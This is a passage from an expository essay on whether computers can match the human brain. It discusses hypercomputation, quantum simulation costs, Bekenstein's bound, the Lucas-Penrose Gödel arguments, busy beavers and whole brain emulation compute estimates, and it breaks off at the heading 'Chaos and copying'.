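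In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir report two replies by the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky. He thought such a complicated starting shape was unlikely to arise naturally, and he pointed out that physics is never accurate beyond a few decimal digits. He still took the result to show that physical processes need not preserve computability. Both replies are very strong when applied to a brain. The constant thermal motion of molecules in brain tissue would swamp a pattern finer than a molecule long before the pattern could affect whether a neuron fires.

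General relativity provides a more exotic candidate for a physical process that no computer can reproduce. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain a path along which a traveller sees the whole of another object's endless future in a finite time by her own clock, say an hour. Suppose she wants to know whether a certain program ever stops, a question that no Turing machine can answer for every program. She starts the program on an ordinary computer that will signal her if it stops, then sets off along such a path, perhaps near a huge rotating black hole. If a signal reaches her within the hour, she knows that the program stops, and if none does, she knows that it never stops.

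Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether anyone could build this device. The signal might reach the traveller with so much energy that it destroyed her, and the computer might need unlimited memory. István Németi and his colleagues have proposed solutions to both problems and suggest that people might one day build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a machine that has to run for ever will break down with probability 1. But brains certainly don't work like this. Gravity does make time pass faster at the top of the head than 15 centimetres lower, but only by about 1.6 parts in 10^17, which adds up to at most about 40 billionths of a second over an eighty-year life.

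Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied a candidate that looks more like a brain, a neural network whose connection weights are real numbers with infinitely many digits. One such weight can hold an infinite list of answers. For example, its first binary digit could be 1 if program 1 stops and 0 if it doesn't, its second digit could do the same for program 2, and so on. A network that could read these digits could tell whether any given program stops, which no Turing machine can do for every program.

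The network can easily read off the binary digits if no errors occur. In a simplified version, it doubles the number and checks whether the result is at least 1. If so, it records a 1 and subtracts 1 from the result. Otherwise, it records a 0. It then repeats the process with what remains. For example, 0.625 is 0.101 in binary. Doubling it gives 1.25, so the first digit is 1 and 0.25 remains. Doubling 0.25 gives 0.5, so the second digit is 0. Doubling 0.5 gives 1, so the third digit is 1.

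But each doubling also doubles any error in the weight. A weight accurate to one part in a thousand gives about ten correct binary digits, and fifty digits require accuracy of about one part in 10^15. Unlimited digits need unlimited accuracy, which no synapse has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that, to set the weight, a builder would already need some way to solve the problem that the network is supposed to solve.

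Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, analysed a general model of such systems that includes noisy analogue neural networks and networks of spiking neurons. They proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of analogue noise reduces the power of these systems to that of finite automata, which have no tape. A finite automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, which takes only two states, but it cannot check whether the brackets balance in strings of every length, because the number of unclosed brackets it must track can grow without limit.

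So noise makes a brain less powerful than a Turing machine in this respect. A person without a pencil eventually loses count of the brackets. A laptop is also limited, since its memory is finite and it is, strictly speaking, a finite automaton. Given Maass and Orponen's result, a critic who uses infinitely precise weights to argue that people surpass machines must show that brains have no noise at all, but neuroscientists observe noise in them all the time.

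A truly random process would almost certainly produce a sequence that no Turing machine could print, but only if it ran for ever. Copeland and Shagrir accept that the bold thesis is false if the universe contains both genuine randomness and unlimited memory. A brain, however, produces only finite sequences, and a Turing machine can print any finite sequence, so randomness does not help the critic here. If some of a neuron's behaviour is random, an emulation has to match the probabilities rather than the individual outcomes, which it can do with a hardware source of random numbers. Turing discussed machines with a "random element" in 1950.

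### What quantum mechanics costs

Quantum mechanics raises the cost of simulation. Take a particle that has two possible states when measured, which we can call 0 and 1. Before measurement, its state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, which determine the probability of each result. Two such particles have four possible joint results, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and in general their state needs an amplitude for each. Every added particle doubles the list:

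| Particles | Amplitudes | Storage at 16 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 bytes |
| 30 | about 10^9 | about 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | about 10^15 | about 18 million gigabytes |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | about 20 billion amplitudes for every atom in the observable universe |

A classical computer with enough memory could store the list, apply the equations of quantum mechanics to it in small steps, and use random numbers to choose a measurement result with the right probability. The behaviour of 300 particles is therefore computable, but it is not tractable by this method because the work grows exponentially with the number of particles. Nobody knows a classical method that avoids this growth for every quantum system, or has proved that none exists.

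Many systems take much less computation to simulate. If the 300 particles are not entangled, so that each has its own definite quantum state, 600 amplitudes are enough to describe them. A quantum computer can also simulate entangled particles, because its parts can be entangled in the same way. If the particles interact only a few at a time, the number of steps it needs grows polynomially with the number of particles. The exponential growth is therefore an obstacle for classical computers, but not for machines in general.

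Whether quantum effects matter for simulating a brain depends on whether the brain uses entanglement or superposition (a combination of states such as 0 and 1) in thinking. All chemistry is quantum mechanical, including that of neurons, so the question is whether superpositions last long enough to influence which neurons fire. The physicist Max Tegmark estimated in 2000 that collisions with surrounding particles would destroy a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing in about 10^−20 seconds. For microtubules, the protein tubes inside cells where Penrose and Stuart Hameroff propose that quantum processes occur, he estimated about 10^−13 seconds. Neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire, ten billion times longer than the microtubule estimate. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed Tegmark's model and calculated that superpositions in microtubules might last between 10^−5 and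 10^−4 seconds, which is still less time than a neuron takes to fire.

These are theoretical estimates, and both depend on disputed assumptions about conditions inside the cell. They do not prove that brains make no use of quantum effects, but there is also no positive support for such effects. Copeland and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence for Penrose's claim that the brain does something uncomputable, which he bases mainly on Gödel's theorem. Deutsch, who helped to found quantum computing, wrote in his Oxford Martin School essay that he and most researchers in the field find it implausible that quantum effects are the source of the brain's unique abilities.

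Even if the brain is a quantum computer of the ordinary kind, machines could still match it. A classical computer might take an impractically long time, but engineers could build a quantum computer. Only uncomputable physics of the kind Penrose proposes would stop both kinds of computer from reproducing what the brain does, and it would not rule out an artificial device that used the same physics.

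### A finite brain

One argument avoids most of these disputes about physical laws, because it relies only on the brain's limited size and mass. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 that there is a maximum amount of information that a region of space can contain. For an object with mass m that fits inside a sphere of radius R, the limit in bits is

I ≤ 2πcRm / (ħ ln 2)

where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.055 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. A brain has a mass of about 1.5 kilograms and roughly the volume of a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres. The top of the fraction is then 2π × (3.00 × 10^8) × 0.067 × 1.5, or about 1.89 × 10^8, and the bottom is about 7.31 × 10^−35. Dividing gives about 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

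Bekenstein derived the limit from the theory of black holes, and nobody has tested it directly. Deutsch used a looser version that depends only on the region's surface area, and he too made his conclusion conditional on that theory. For a sphere of this size, the looser version allows about 8 × 10^67 bits. Here it matters only that the number is finite.

A brain that holds at most 2.6 × 10^42 bits has at most 2^(2.6 × 10^42) distinguishable states. The signals that reach it in any short interval also have a finite number of distinguishable patterns. So a finite table can list, for every state and every pattern of input, the odds of each possible next state and output. A finite machine that followed this table, with the odds rounded finely enough, would behave as the brain does. The table exists even if Penrose is right about physics, because only a problem with infinitely many cases can be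 uncomputable.

The proof doesn't show how to find the right machine. For example, nobody could ever calculate the digit of π in position 10^(10^100) by any known method. Yet if ten one-line programs each print a different digit from 0 to 9, one of them prints the right answer. That program would run on any computer, but knowing that it exists doesn't help anyone pick it out from the other nine. Picking out the right table for a brain is vastly harder. The table would have at least 10^(7.8 × 10^41) rows if the brain came anywhere near Bekenstein's limit, so nobody could write it down, let alone fill it in by watching a brain.

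A practical machine would have to replace the table with a compact rule for calculating each next state. Even storing just the current state would take a ball of silicon about 46 kilometres across, if the brain held as much information as Bekenstein's limit allows and each silicon atom stored one bit. Estimates of what a brain actually uses are far lower, because most of the physical detail that the limit allows for has no effect on behaviour. But the fact that a brain has a finite number of states doesn't show which details matter or guarantee that anyone could discover the rule. Deutsch's principle goes further because it implies that a program could calculate the brain's behaviour from the laws of physics, though whoever ran the program would still have to find out the brain's starting state.

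## Does Gödel's theorem put human reasoning beyond machines?

The best-known argument that people can do something no computer can reproduce comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic that a machine can apply leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. J. R. Lucas and later Roger Penrose argued that mathematicians can still see that those truths hold, so their reasoning cannot consist of running a program. If they are right, no computer can match the brain's processing.

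### A sentence that its own system cannot prove

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, all explicit enough for a machine to check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and proof by induction.

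Gödel gave every formula and every proof a code number, much as Turing later did for machines. The claim that one string of symbols proves another then becomes a claim about two whole numbers, which the system can check by calculation. For any such system F, Gödel used these codes to construct a sentence G equivalent to "F does not prove G".

Suppose F proves G. F can then check the proof by calculation, so it also proves that a proof of G exists. But G is the statement that no such proof exists, so F has proved a statement and its negation, and is inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and so G is true. This is the first incompleteness theorem. The second is that if F is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

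Adding G to the axioms lets the system prove G, but the enlarged system has a Gödel sentence of its own. Koellner (2018) describes a similar sequence of ever stronger systems in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Second-order arithmetic, which also covers sets of numbers, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent but cannot prove its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, and so on.

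### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued in four steps:

1. A machine has finitely many parts, so it has a fixed stock of starting assumptions and of types of operation. The arithmetical statements it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G, which the machine cannot produce as true.
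3. A mathematician who follows Gödel's proof can see that G is true.
4. She can therefore do something the machine cannot, so the machine is not an adequate model of her mind.

Lucas compared the dispute to a game in which the believer in mechanical minds moves first by specifying a machine. If the believer then builds a second machine that has the first machine's Gödel sentence, G, as an axiom, the mathematician moves on to the second machine's Gödel sentence. A machine that adds Gödel sentences automatically must follow some finite rule, so the enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence. A machine that sometimes chooses at random among permitted steps has the same limitation.

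The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that, if Lucas is right, no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as people. But Lucas admitted that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect, and that the question they fail is a niggling one. He was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. An average person has human-level cognition without being able to follow Gödel's proof, so even a sound version of the argument would not by itself show that machines cannot reach human level. It would still matter, because it would show that some human thinking is not computable, and whatever made it so might also be necessary for more ordinary abilities.

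### Who knows that F is consistent?

The weak point is the third step. Gödel's proof shows that if F is consistent, then G is true. But Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and Lucas gives no good reason to think that she could. A system that captured all her reasoning might be as complicated as her brain, which would make it hard for her to tell whether it is consistent.

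Consistency can be hard to recognise even in a very short system. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Suppose we add it to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If the conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample. Checking every pair of smaller primes would prove this within Peano arithmetic, so the new system is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true, so the system is consistent. Anyone who knew whether this system is consistent would therefore know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true.

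Koellner makes the same point with the unsolved Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who says that an ideal mathematician could recognise the consistency of every consistent system is assuming the argument's conclusion, because no Turing machine has that ability.

Lucas knew that his argument needed the premise that human reasoning is consistent, and he defended it. He said that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy, and withdraw one of the two statements when they notice. An inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas sane people do not assert everything. He also thought that we must assume our own consistency for thought to be possible.

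These considerations may entitle a mathematician to say "I am consistent", but not to say that F is consistent, because F would look to her like an enormous program with nothing to identify it as hers. Even for the first statement, they are not very secure grounds. Lucas conceded that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in ordinary thinking, turned out to be inconsistent. Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, had built a system on similar ideas before Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in it.

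### Machines that may be wrong

Turing had answered what he called the mathematical objection in 1950, arguing that nobody had proved that people are free of the limits that apply to machines, that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out one machine has not beaten all machines at once. Lucas had a fair answer to the last point. Anyone who believes the mind is mechanical must hold that some particular machine can do everything a person can, so it is enough to find a fault in each candidate. The other two points still hold. In a 1947 lecture, Turing had also said that nothing follows from the theorems about how intelligent a machine may be if it is not claimed to be infallible.

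Gödel's theorem does not always apply to a fallible machine that corrects itself, although Lucas thought it did. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold showed this in 1965 when they studied machines that may change their answers. Suppose a program must report whether other programs ever stop. It answers "never" at once, then runs the program in question and changes its answer if that program stops. It changes each answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. No Turing machine can always be right if its first answer has to stand.

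If this program is asked whether a search through F's proofs for a contradiction will ever stop, it answers no. That amounts to saying that F is consistent, and if F is consistent, the program never changes that answer. It therefore ends up accepting the Gödel sentence of every consistent system. Its final answers are not the theorems of any formal system, so Lucas's first step fails for it. The program is extremely simple and has no insight into mathematics. It cannot tell when an answer is final, but mathematicians who trust a set of axioms until someone finds a contradiction are in much the same position.

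### Gödel's own conclusion

Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967 that Lucas's reasoning leaves open the possibility that we are machines but cannot find out which ones. Koellner shows that Gödel had already seen this in a 1951 lecture. Gödel said some finite rule might produce everything people can prove, but if so, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. They would then mistake their inability to understand themselves for a sign that the mind has no limits.

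Gödel concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable for people. Let K be everything an ideal human mathematician could ever prove, and assume she never proves a falsehood. Suppose some machine produces exactly the statements in K. They are all true and therefore consistent, so the machine's Gödel sentence is true but not in K. Its negation is false, so it isn't in K either. The Gödel sentence is therefore a problem about whole numbers that no human could ever settle.

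Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he did not think he could prove either. The brain appeared to him to be a finite machine, so he inferred that a mind that surpassed all machines could not be reduced to a brain.

Koellner tests these claims in a formal theory of what an ideal mathematician can prove. The theory is deliberately generous to Lucas. Its mathematician knows every truth of elementary logic, draws every consequence of what she knows, is never wrong, and knows that she knows what she knows. Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of this theory. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson established how three versions of the claim that she is a machine fare in it:

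| Claim | Compatible with the theory? |
|---|---|
| Some machine proves exactly what she can prove | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| She knows that some machine does | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that she knows does | No (Reinhardt) |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. Someone can know that one of the tickets in a raffle will win without knowing which one. Similarly, the mathematician can know that she is a machine without knowing which machine she is. Koellner concludes that no argument from these assumptions can show that the mind surpasses every machine. Lucas would need stronger assumptions, and it is hard to see which of his assumptions this theory leaves out.

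The disjunction describes an ideal mathematician who knows every truth of elementary logic, even though most of these truths contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. A real mathematician proves only finitely many theorems before she dies, and some Turing machine could print a list of them all. Koellner doubts that the idealisation is justified, and without it the argument does not apply to what a brain does in a lifetime.

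### Penrose's second argument

Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and tried to fill the gap in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He first argued that mathematicians could inspect F and see that each axiom is true and each rule valid, since they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers objects that F might be a simulation of a whole brain, which does not come with a list of axioms. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but one of the rules may then be about as complicated as the original program, and nobody could see by inspection that it was valid.

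*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument, which Chalmers thought most commentators had missed. A mathematician supposes, for the sake of argument, that a system F captures all her methods of proof, which she expresses as "I am F". She trusts her methods, so on this supposition F proves only truths. So does F′, which is F with "I am F" added as an axiom. She has therefore shown that if she is F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ has all her methods and the supposition too, so it should be able to prove that sentence, and by Gödel's theorem it cannot. She concludes that she is not F, and she can repeat the reasoning for any other system.

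This argument doesn't require her to inspect F or to know that she is F. Chalmers found none of the usual flaws in it and came to think that the problem was the seemingly harmless assumption that she knows her own methods are sound. Building on a suggestion by Daryl McCullough, he showed that a thinker who is certain of her own consistency falls into contradiction whether or not she is a machine.

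Suppose a reasoner can do arithmetic and is certain that her beliefs are consistent. She also knows that she draws simple consequences from her beliefs, and that whenever she believes something, she believes that she believes it. Gödel's method supplies a sentence S equivalent to "I do not believe S". She reasons that if she believed S, she would believe that she believes it. She would also believe that she does not believe it, because that is what S states, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. Since she is certain that they are consistent, she concludes that she does not believe S. That is what S states, so she now believes S, and her beliefs are inconsistent.

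This reasoning doesn't depend on her being a machine and would apply equally to an immaterial soul. So the contradiction in Penrose's argument gives no special reason to reject the supposition that she is F, and Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it beyond all doubt.

Penrose (1996) replied that the contradiction appears only if the thinker may assert statements of every kind. He restricts the argument to statements that a particular computation never stops. The sentence S is not one of these, so the thinker never has to assert or deny it. He imagines a thinker who asserts all the true statements of this kind and no false ones, and who can trust her own verdicts without contradiction. This shows that trusting oneself is not always contradictory. But he still has to reason about truth and about what the mathematician can prove, and he needs rules for doing so that do not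 produce paradoxes.

Koellner's sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (2018), supplies such rules. In the resulting system, Gödel's disjunction is still provable, but Penrose's argument is invalid, and nobody can prove or refute either half of the disjunction. The result also holds under stronger assumptions about what the ideal mathematician can prove. Galvan and Antonella Corradini (2021) defend the two steps that Koellner rejects, though they too find the argument partly inconclusive. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, finds that no consistent theory can express the argument straightforwardly. He does construct a consistent theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but considers the resulting argument implausible.

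Koellner's result does not support the idea that logic can prove the mind is a machine. It leaves that question to other evidence, such as findings about the brain from physics and neuroscience.

Collins (2001), in *On the Compatibility Between Physics and Intelligent Organisms*, offers a different reply to Penrose, arguing that an intelligent program would have to ask questions as it worked, as a researcher asks her employer what a task means. To turn it into the fixed program that the theorem requires, someone would have to record the answers in advance. But the theorem concerns the program together with its recorded answers, so adding the answers changes the problem and may change the questions the program asks. The possibility of simulating the employer along with the researcher weakens this reply, because nobody would then have to record any answers, and the code would be complete before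 anyone set the problem.

### Busy beavers

Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues replaced Gödel sentences with a competition between Turing machines in *A New Gödelian Argument for Hypercomputing Minds Based on the Busy Beaver Problem* (2006). The competing machines all have n states, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape of 0s. Some run forever, and S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine that stops. The first four values of S(n) are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

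No Turing machine can calculate S(n) for every n. If one could, it could also determine whether any given n-state machine ever stops, by running that machine for S(n) steps and checking whether it was still going. But no Turing machine can determine this for every machine.

Bringsjord and his colleagues worked with a closely related number, the most 1s that such a machine can leave on its tape. They argued that if people can determine this number for machines with n states, they will eventually be able to determine it for n + 1. Since people have already determined the first few values, they concluded that people could eventually determine every value, which no Turing machine can do.

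In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock had found a machine that runs for that many steps in 1989. The hard part was to show that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping. After removing redundant cases, the collaborators' programs had to settle whether each of 181,385,789 machines ever stops. The collaborators checked the result with a proof assistant called Coq, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

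Bringsjord could count the proof for five states as another success for his step from n to n + 1. But the proof is not evidence that humans have an ability machines lack. It is a derivation in a formal system, so a Turing machine that listed every theorem of that system would eventually reach it. People and computers also found it together, more than forty years after the proof for four states.

The step from n to n + 1 already looks doubtful at six states. To determine S(6), mathematicians would have to settle whether a machine called Antihydra ever stops, a problem that resembles the notoriously difficult Collatz conjecture. The step is much harder to defend at 745 states. In 2023 Johannes Riebel described a machine of that size that stops only if it finds a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Anyone who knew S(745) could therefore find out, in principle, whether ZFC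 is consistent, and if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(745). Anyone who assumes that people will eventually determine every value of S is therefore assuming, as Lucas had to, that people can recognise consistency.

### From logic to physics

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino apply incompleteness to the whole universe. They treat a final theory of physics as a set of axioms from which algorithms generate space and time. Gödel's theorem and related results imply that such a theory would leave some truths unproved. They infer that parts of reality are accessible only to "non-algorithmic understanding", and that no algorithm could simulate the universe.

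The argument from Gödel's theorem fails because a computer can simulate a system without being able to predict everything about it. No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life, whether the pattern will eventually die out, yet a laptop can run any finite pattern step by step. Incompleteness therefore counts against the "super-bold" thesis that a computer can answer every question about a physical system, but not against the "bold" thesis that it can simulate the system. Lucas and Penrose tried to show that non-algorithmic understanding exists, but their arguments have not shown this.

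In Collins's summary of Penrose's argument, the known laws of physics are computable and appear to govern all biology, so a big enough program could simulate a mathematician. Penrose thinks Gödel's theorem rules this out, so he infers that the known laws are incomplete and that some undiscovered, noncomputable physics is at work in the brain.

He looks for it in quantum measurement. Left to itself, the basic equation of quantum mechanics yields a superposition of possible outcomes, while observers find only one. Penrose (2012), in *Foreword to A Computable Universe*, argues for changing the theory to deal with this. On his proposal, which he calls objective reduction, a superposition of two different arrangements of mass collapses by itself after a time of roughly

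τ = ħ / E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements. A collapse after 25 milliseconds, for example, requires a difference of about 4 × 10^−33 joules. In ordinary quantum mechanics the outcome is random. Penrose suggests that in the brain something noncomputable selects it.

Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, proposed that this happens in microtubules. The combined theory is called orchestrated objective reduction because the microtubules are supposed to orchestrate the collapses. An early version linked the collapses to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, so superpositions had to last about 25 milliseconds. In their reply to Tegmark, Hameroff and two colleagues argued that charged particles and ordered water around microtubules could shield superpositions and make them last 10 to 100 milliseconds, about a thousand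 times longer than they estimated without it. That would be long enough, but the figure was theoretical, not measured. Hameroff and Penrose revised the theory in 2014 to allow much faster collapses.

Some parts of the theory have much more evidence behind them than others. Physicists working under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy tested whether gravity causes collapse by looking for the faint radiation that a simple version of the idea predicts. In 2020 they reported finding none, which ruled out that version but not versions in which collapse emits no radiation.

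The evidence about microtubules is suggestive but indirect. In 2024 Michael Wiest and colleagues reported that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. In 2025 Wiest argued that such findings support the quantum theory. The findings suggest that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia. But microtubules also carry materials around the cell and hold it in shape, so the drug could have delayed unconsciousness through ordinary chemistry.

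None of this bears on whether the outcomes of collapse are noncomputable, which is the only claim in the theory that would stop a computer from matching a brain. Experiments could not show this directly, because any finite list of results is computable. Support would have to come from a well-tested physical theory that implied noncomputable outcomes, and Penrose has not yet supplied one. He expects such a theory because of the argument from Gödel's theorem, so if that argument fails, the proposal loses its main support.

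If Penrose were right, ordinary computers could not fully match human thought, but a device that used the same quantum collapses as the brain might. Guerzhoy notes that Penrose allows cognition to be some kind of computation, but not the kind a Turing machine performs. Lucas also allowed that people might one day create a mind out of very complicated systems of "valves and relays". He would not call it a machine, though, because his definition excluded any system that could answer the Gödel question correctly.

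## The arguments from copying the brain and from evolution

If neither physics nor logic gives human thought a power that machines must lack, there should be some way to build a machine that matches it. Chalmers gives two reasons to think people can build one. They could copy a working example, the human brain. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

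### The emulation argument

Chalmers sets out the first argument like this:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be AI.

Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

As before, "AI" means AI of at least human level, and "before long" means within centuries. If building such AI took ten thousand years, Chalmers's forecast would be wrong, but human-level machines would still be possible in principle.

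Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that every other organ appears to be a machine made of law-governed parts, and that nothing known in biology or physics makes the brain an exception. A dualist can answer that no other organ has a mind. But if a nonphysical mind steered the brain, some neurons would have to fire when their inputs and chemistry would not cause them to. Nobody has observed this, although researchers haven't watched most of the brain's cells closely enough to rule it out. Chalmers adds that engineers might be able to emulate even a nonphysical influence, though this is not obvious.

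The third premise is close to true by definition if intelligence is judged by behaviour. Some critics objected that an emulation would lack a body and a culture, which they considered crucial to intelligence. Chalmers replied that engineers could simulate those too, or could put the system in a robot body among other intelligent beings.

Simulating a body and its surroundings would add little to the computation needed to emulate a brain, according to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a workshop in Oxford. They estimated that simulating the body's muscles would take about 10^14 operations a second, and a convincing environment for all the senses a few times more. Their estimate for even a fairly simple model of the brain's individual neurons was more than a thousand times higher. But they warned that some learned control of movement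 resides in the spinal cord. An emulation that left it out might need months of practice, like a patient in rehabilitation, before it could stand.

The second premise is the hardest to establish. Chalmers supports it partly by claiming that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and can therefore simulate any machine by simulating its smallest parts. This is a form of the bold physical Church–Turing thesis, which is unproven but very plausible for brains. He also points out that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and have found no limit so far. That is a good reason to expect more progress, but there could still be a limit they haven't found.

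Chalmers's reply to Penrose, that the artificial system need not be a classical computer, also applies to Lucas and Dreyfus. Dreyfus argued against the idea that the brain applies explicit rules to symbols. He allowed that it might work through "subsymbolic" processes, and engineers can build networks that work this way, learning by adjusting the strengths of their connections.

Selmer Bringsjord, who proposed the busy beaver argument, objected that a machine limited to what Turing machines can do could never create a machine that can do more. Chalmers answered that this holds only for a machine restricted to its internal resources and digital inputs and outputs. A computer that controls a robot arm in a laboratory can use computable instructions to make the arm assemble a device that exploits some noncomputable process in nature.

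If engineers had to use the approach this reply describes, the premise that a computer can match the brain's processing would be false, and only the conclusion that some machine can have human-level cognition would remain.

### What an emulation has to copy

Sandberg and Bostrom describe the basic procedure as scanning a brain's structure in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running it. They distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation that reproduces only some of the system's properties. A programmer can emulate an old games console by copying what its chips do at each step, without knowing the plot of any game. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly think that someone who knew the brain's parts and the local rules for how they interact could emulate it without understanding how those parts produce intelligence.

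The builder does need to know which details matter, but can include any that are in doubt, such as a certain protein. A model with irrelevant details still works, though it takes more computing power to run. An essay in The New Atlantis therefore overstates the difficulty when it claims that nobody can emulate a brain until researchers have found out which of its physical properties they can leave out.

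How much the builder can leave out depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict how a laser beam will grow or fade without tracking each atom that interacts with the light. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies influence large ones, so predicting the large ones requires simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain, like a laser, has some level between atoms and the whole brain below which details stop affecting the larger pattern. Researchers could test this by modeling a small piece of brain at several levels of detail and checking where the results begin to differ.

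The roadmap estimates what each level of detail would demand for a human brain running in real time:

| What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 8,000 | 10^18 |
| Voltages and currents within each neuron | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| The above, plus concentrations of small molecules | 10^6 | 10^25 |
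| Every molecule separately | 3 × 10^14 | 10^43 |

The figure of 10^22, for example, comes from dividing the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments and updating each one 10,000 times a second, with about 1,000 operations per update.

In an informal poll of the workshop's participants, the consensus was that an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between individual spikes and concentrations of small molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom also considered processes that such models often omit. They thought an emulation would very likely need to include undiscovered chemical messengers and ion channels, but expected these to behave like the known ones. They thought it possible that an emulation would also need to include glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. This would increase the storage required at least tenfold, but the computation by less, because glia change slowly.

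Sandberg and Bostrom say that brain emulation would be infeasible without scale separation, meaning a level below which finer detail can be ignored. Emulation might then be impossible in practice, because a machine that tracked every molecule would have to be about 5 × 10^24 times as fast as today's leading supercomputers. It would still be possible in principle, provided that the known physical laws govern the molecules.

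### How fast a computer must be

A machine might match a brain's abilities with far less computation than copying the brain's parts would take. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how much computation would be enough.

The method he relies on most counts the signals in the brain. A human brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives on average 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes reach synapses every second. If a model takes 1 to 100 operations to work out the effects of each spike, it must perform 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

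Another method starts with a part of the brain whose function engineers can already reproduce. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a program needs about 10^9 operations a second to do the work of the retina. The brain is about 75,000 times larger than the retina, so he multiplied by that number and got roughly 10^14 operations a second. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, because it is unclear how much computation it would take to fully replace the retina, and the rest of the brain may work differently.

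The brain's energy supply suggests an upper bound on the computation needed to match it. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A brain uses about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Carlsmith doubts that matching the brain would take more operations than such bounds suggest, though he doesn't consider the method conclusive. He mentions a fourth method, based on how much information the brain's parts send one another, but had not checked its estimates.

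Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 are needed. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he spoke to may have favoured low figures. He also assumes the right software, which may be very hard to create.

In 2020 Carlsmith compared his range with a graphics chip that performed about 10^14 operations a second and cost about $10,000, and with Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which performed about 4 × 10^17 and cost about $1 billion. A single Nvidia H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the reduced precision that AI programs use, which matches his central estimate. El Capitan, the fastest machine on the Top500 list of November 2025, performed about 1.8 × 10^18 at high precision,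 which exceeds the top of his main range.

Memory is harder to supply. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing Sandberg and Bostrom's model of individual spikes would take 100,000 of them. The company xAI put about that many into one data centre in 2024. The next level of detail needs only a little more storage but 10,000 times as many operations, about 5,500 times what El Capitan can perform. If Carlsmith's estimates are right, computers are already fast enough to match a brain's abilities. But they are far too slow to emulate a brain in real time if the emulation has to track the currents within each neuron. With enough memory, they could run the same emulation more slowly.

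### Chaos and copying

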